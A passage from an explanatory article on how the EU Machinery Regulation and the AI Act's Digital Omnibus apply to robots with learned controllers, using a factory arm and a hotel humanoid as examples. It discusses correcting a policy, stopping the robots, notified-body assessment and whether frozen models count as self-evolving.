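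Finally, it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it stays safe. An engineer can lower the arm's speed cap by editing a line and can read the result, but can't correct a policy that way if it has started to grip castings by a sharp edge. The maker can retrain the policy, which may alter other movements and means repeating the tests, or return to an earlier version. Going back is quicker, so a maker would do well to keep a tested version ready on the robot.

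### Learning after the sale

Section 1.2.1 forbids changes to settings or rules, whether made by the machine or its operators, if they could lead to a hazardous situation. The ban explicitly includes the learning phase. The arm could therefore keep refining its grip in the factory while its scanner and speed cap stay fixed, provided that a worse grip can't cause it to throw a casting. The humanoid has less freedom, because almost any change to its walking policy could make it fall. Its maker would have to train a copy of the policy elsewhere and test the result before loading it.

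The maker's risk assessment has to cover hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. For the arm, these might come from new shapes of casting. A humanoid maker that plans to add a skill every month cannot yet describe the twelfth skill, but it could instead set limits on force, speed and load that every update must meet, and assess those limits.

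*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep improving after deployment, describes this as certifying a process rather than a fixed behaviour. It finds that robot-safety standards provide no clear way to recertify a machine as it changes. It also reports that changes are easier to audit when they are in code or small add-on modules rather than in the model's main parameters.

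The Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines narrowly as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls for certain new protective measures. A manufacturer that announces future skills therefore avoids this requirement, although it should have assessed their risks before the first sale. If the hotel itself retrains the humanoid to carry boiling water, the hotel may have to do the new assessment.

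### Announcing the next movement

Annex III requires makers of self-evolving machines, "where relevant", to design them to communicate what they are about to do and why. For example, the arm could shine a light on the casting it will pick up next. That works if the software chooses a casting before planning the movement, but a policy that outputs only the next half-second of movement has no plan beyond that half-second to show.

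The humanoid could say that it is taking a tray to room 12 because the guest ordered breakfast. But a language model may produce that sentence while a VLA produces the movement, so a tester would have to compare the robot's explanation with its movements.

This duty is one of the ergonomic rules and protects operators, who include the people who install, clean and repair the machine. A guest who meets the robot in a corridor is not an operator. A separate rule on moving parts covers psychological stress from interacting with a machine, so a maker should also consider the stress on people who spend all day next to an arm that stops just short of them.

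### Stopping a robot that needs power to stand

After a normal stop, the machine has to cut the energy to its motors. The arm can do this if its brakes hold the joints and its gripper keeps holding the casting. The humanoid falls without power, so it has to sit down or dock first. For a pause between jobs, it could use an operational stop, the Regulation's term for a stop that leaves the power on while the control system checks that the robot stays still.

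The emergency-stop rule allows a humanoid to stop with a controlled crouch. The device must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it must trigger protective movements.

Power failure is the main difficulty. An interruption of the power supply, whatever its cause, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Another rule requires machines to be stable enough not to overturn or fall, and anchoring is the only remedy it lists. A reserve battery could let the humanoid sit down after the main battery fails, but it would not help if a knee motor broke.

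The Regulation does not ban such a robot outright. If a maker cannot meet a requirement given the state of the art, it must come as close as possible. ISO 25785-1 could eventually define how close is sufficient, but only for industrial sites. In a hotel without stairs, a maker would probably struggle to justify legs under this rule, since a wide wheeled base could do the same work and stay upright without power.

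The rule on power failure also covers lost network connections. If the humanoid's planner runs in the cloud, the robot must stay safe when the hotel's wireless network fails.

### When an outside body has to assess the robot

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but Annex I lists exceptions. For the six categories in Part A, the assessment must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. Two of these categories concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in, "in respect only of those systems". The recitals give data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for including them.

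Part B includes conventional devices that detect people. Their makers can assess these devices themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards, which are European standards the EU has accepted as a way to show compliance. Otherwise they too need a notified body, as the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirms.

The table applies these rules to four designs, again supposing that a trained model counts as self-evolving.

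| Design | What a notified body must assess |
|---|---|
| Arm with learned grasping, a laser scanner and a hand-written speed cap | Nothing, if the scanner's maker fully applies harmonised standards |
| Same arm with a learned person detector bought as a separate part | The detector, before its maker sells it |
| Same arm with a learned person detector that the arm's maker built in | The detection system |
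| Humanoid with a learned controller for emergency stops | The stopping system |

The notified body can examine each unit, audit the maker's quality system, or examine a sample and leave the maker to ensure that later units match it. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that a learned component is hard to assess by any of these routes because engineers cannot trace each requirement to a particular part of a trained model, as they can with ordinary software. DGUV Forum (2025), the German accident insurers' journal, concludes that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI systems.

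Locherer and colleagues suggest that makers give the notified body a safety case, as in the York method, and then check its claims while the machine is in use. For example, the system might raise an alarm when its person detector misses someone in five successive images. At ten images a second, that is long enough for a person to walk 80 centimetres. To recognise a miss, the system also needs another way to detect people, which is an argument for keeping the laser scanner.

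All this favours the first design in the table. Because the arm's learned policy decides only how to grip, the maker avoids the cost and delay of an outside assessment, and people nearby get a safety function that an engineer can read.

The two are harder to separate in a humanoid. Its learned walking policy keeps it from falling on people, so a notified body could well treat balance as a safety function. The maker might reply that the robot needs balance to work at all. The Regulation gives that reply some support, since its definition of a safety component excludes parts that a product needs in order to function. But the category for built-in systems refers to safety functions rather than safety components, so the exclusion may not help.

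The rule can also subject a maker to more scrutiny for adding a safeguard. A learned model that refuses dangerous instructions is meant to reduce a risk, so on a literal reading it performs a safety function and needs outside assessment. A rival selling the same robot without such a model would still have to meet the general safety requirements, but would not need an independent check before the sale.

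### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

Most learned robots run a model whose parameters were fixed before sale. Locherer and colleagues point out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the EU's AI Act defines self-evolving behaviour. The policy paper *Embodied AI* (2025) reports the legal scholar Tobias Mahler's view that the wording is an attempt to make the law last as technology changes.

The European Commission has not settled the matter. A 41-member group has been drafting guidance on AI-based safety functions since 2025, according to the Machinery Experts Group's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025). In autumn 2026, the Commission released four chapters of its guide, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November that the draft on AI had not yet received full approval.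 The guide will not be binding, so a court could interpret the law differently.

Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for a broad reading that includes frozen models. It says the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training, whenever the training took place. Intertek sells AI assurance and would gain from this reading, but the recitals partly support it. They cite opacity and dependence on data, which are just as much a problem in a frozen model. They also exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and a neural network is not programmed in that sense.

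The same sentence can support the narrow reading, because a frozen model cannot learn after purchase. The wording of Annex I also supports it. The annex refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and if all machine learning were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing. DGUV Test, the German insurers' testing organisation, also distinguishes systems that stop learning from those that continue, and wants the latter to have no dangerous influence on safety functions.

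The narrow reading seems to fit the regulation's wording better, while the broad reading seems closer to its purpose. Under the narrow reading, the limit on task and movement space would not apply to frozen policies, so it would not cover most of the learned robots now on sale. The duties to keep safety records for a year and to announce planned actions would not apply to them either.

Whether a component needs outside assessment depends on how the maker sells it. A person detector with frozen weights, sold separately, would probably still fall under Part B, and would need assessment by a notified body until suitable standards cover it. If the robot's maker builds in the same detector, it may need no outside assessment under the narrow reading. Until the Commission or a court decides which reading applies, a cautious maker would follow the broad one.

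### The Digital Omnibus

The AI Act has its own rules for high-risk AI, which includes safety components in products that need third-party assessment. These rules cover matters that the Machinery Regulation barely mentions, such as the quality of training data. The Act originally listed machinery in Section A of its first annex, so the rules were to apply to machinery directly.

The European Union changed this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus moves machinery to Section B, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly.

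In return, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. These are rules the Commission writes under powers granted by Parliament and the member states' governments, either of which can block them. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's main technical rules and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after the sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, AI systems built to the AI Act's harmonised standards are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements for machinery.

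The dispute over frozen models also affects these replacement rules, because an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into an arm does not trigger that assessment, the rules may not apply to it either.

### One set of rules or two

The official reason for the move is that the two laws might overlap. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. It describes the duties as reorganised, not removed, though the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. VDMA, the German machinery industry association, had campaigned for the move as a way to cut bureaucracy. However, it preferred the original rules to a halfway solution, which it warned could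 create even more confusion.

The overlap may have been smaller than this suggests. Under the earlier arrangement, as Locherer and colleagues describe it, a maker would have followed the Machinery Regulation's procedure, added the AI Act's requirements to the same technical file and issued a single declaration. The AI Act would have added work, but much of it concerned training data and access to the model, which the machinery rules did not cover. The union federation industriAll Europe asked for evidence that the burden was disproportionate.

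Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation set out the unions' objection in Social Europe. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the Omnibus leaves such systems without AI-specific law until as late as August 2028, and that standards "cannot replace the law" in the meantime. industriAll Europe calls the result a major regulatory gap and rejects the description of the move as a technical adjustment.

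Their complaint about timing is weaker than it looks, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for products that remain in Section A until the same date in August 2028. Leaving machinery in Section A would not have protected the forklift driver any sooner. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation also requires records for self-evolving safety systems, though only authorities can demand them.

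The unions have a stronger case about what the new rules will contain. Before the Omnibus, anyone could read the duties that would eventually apply, but now the Commission has to write them. If it misses the deadline, the Machinery Regulation's own rules for self-evolving systems will still apply, but machinery will lack the AI Act's further duties, such as those on training data, after they have begun to apply to other products. The list the Commission must work from also omits the AI Act's article on conformity assessment. According to Locherer and colleagues, that article would allow a notified body to examine the training data and the model and ask for retraining. Unless the Commission adds an equivalent, an assessor may have to judge the forklift's person detector without the right to do any of this.
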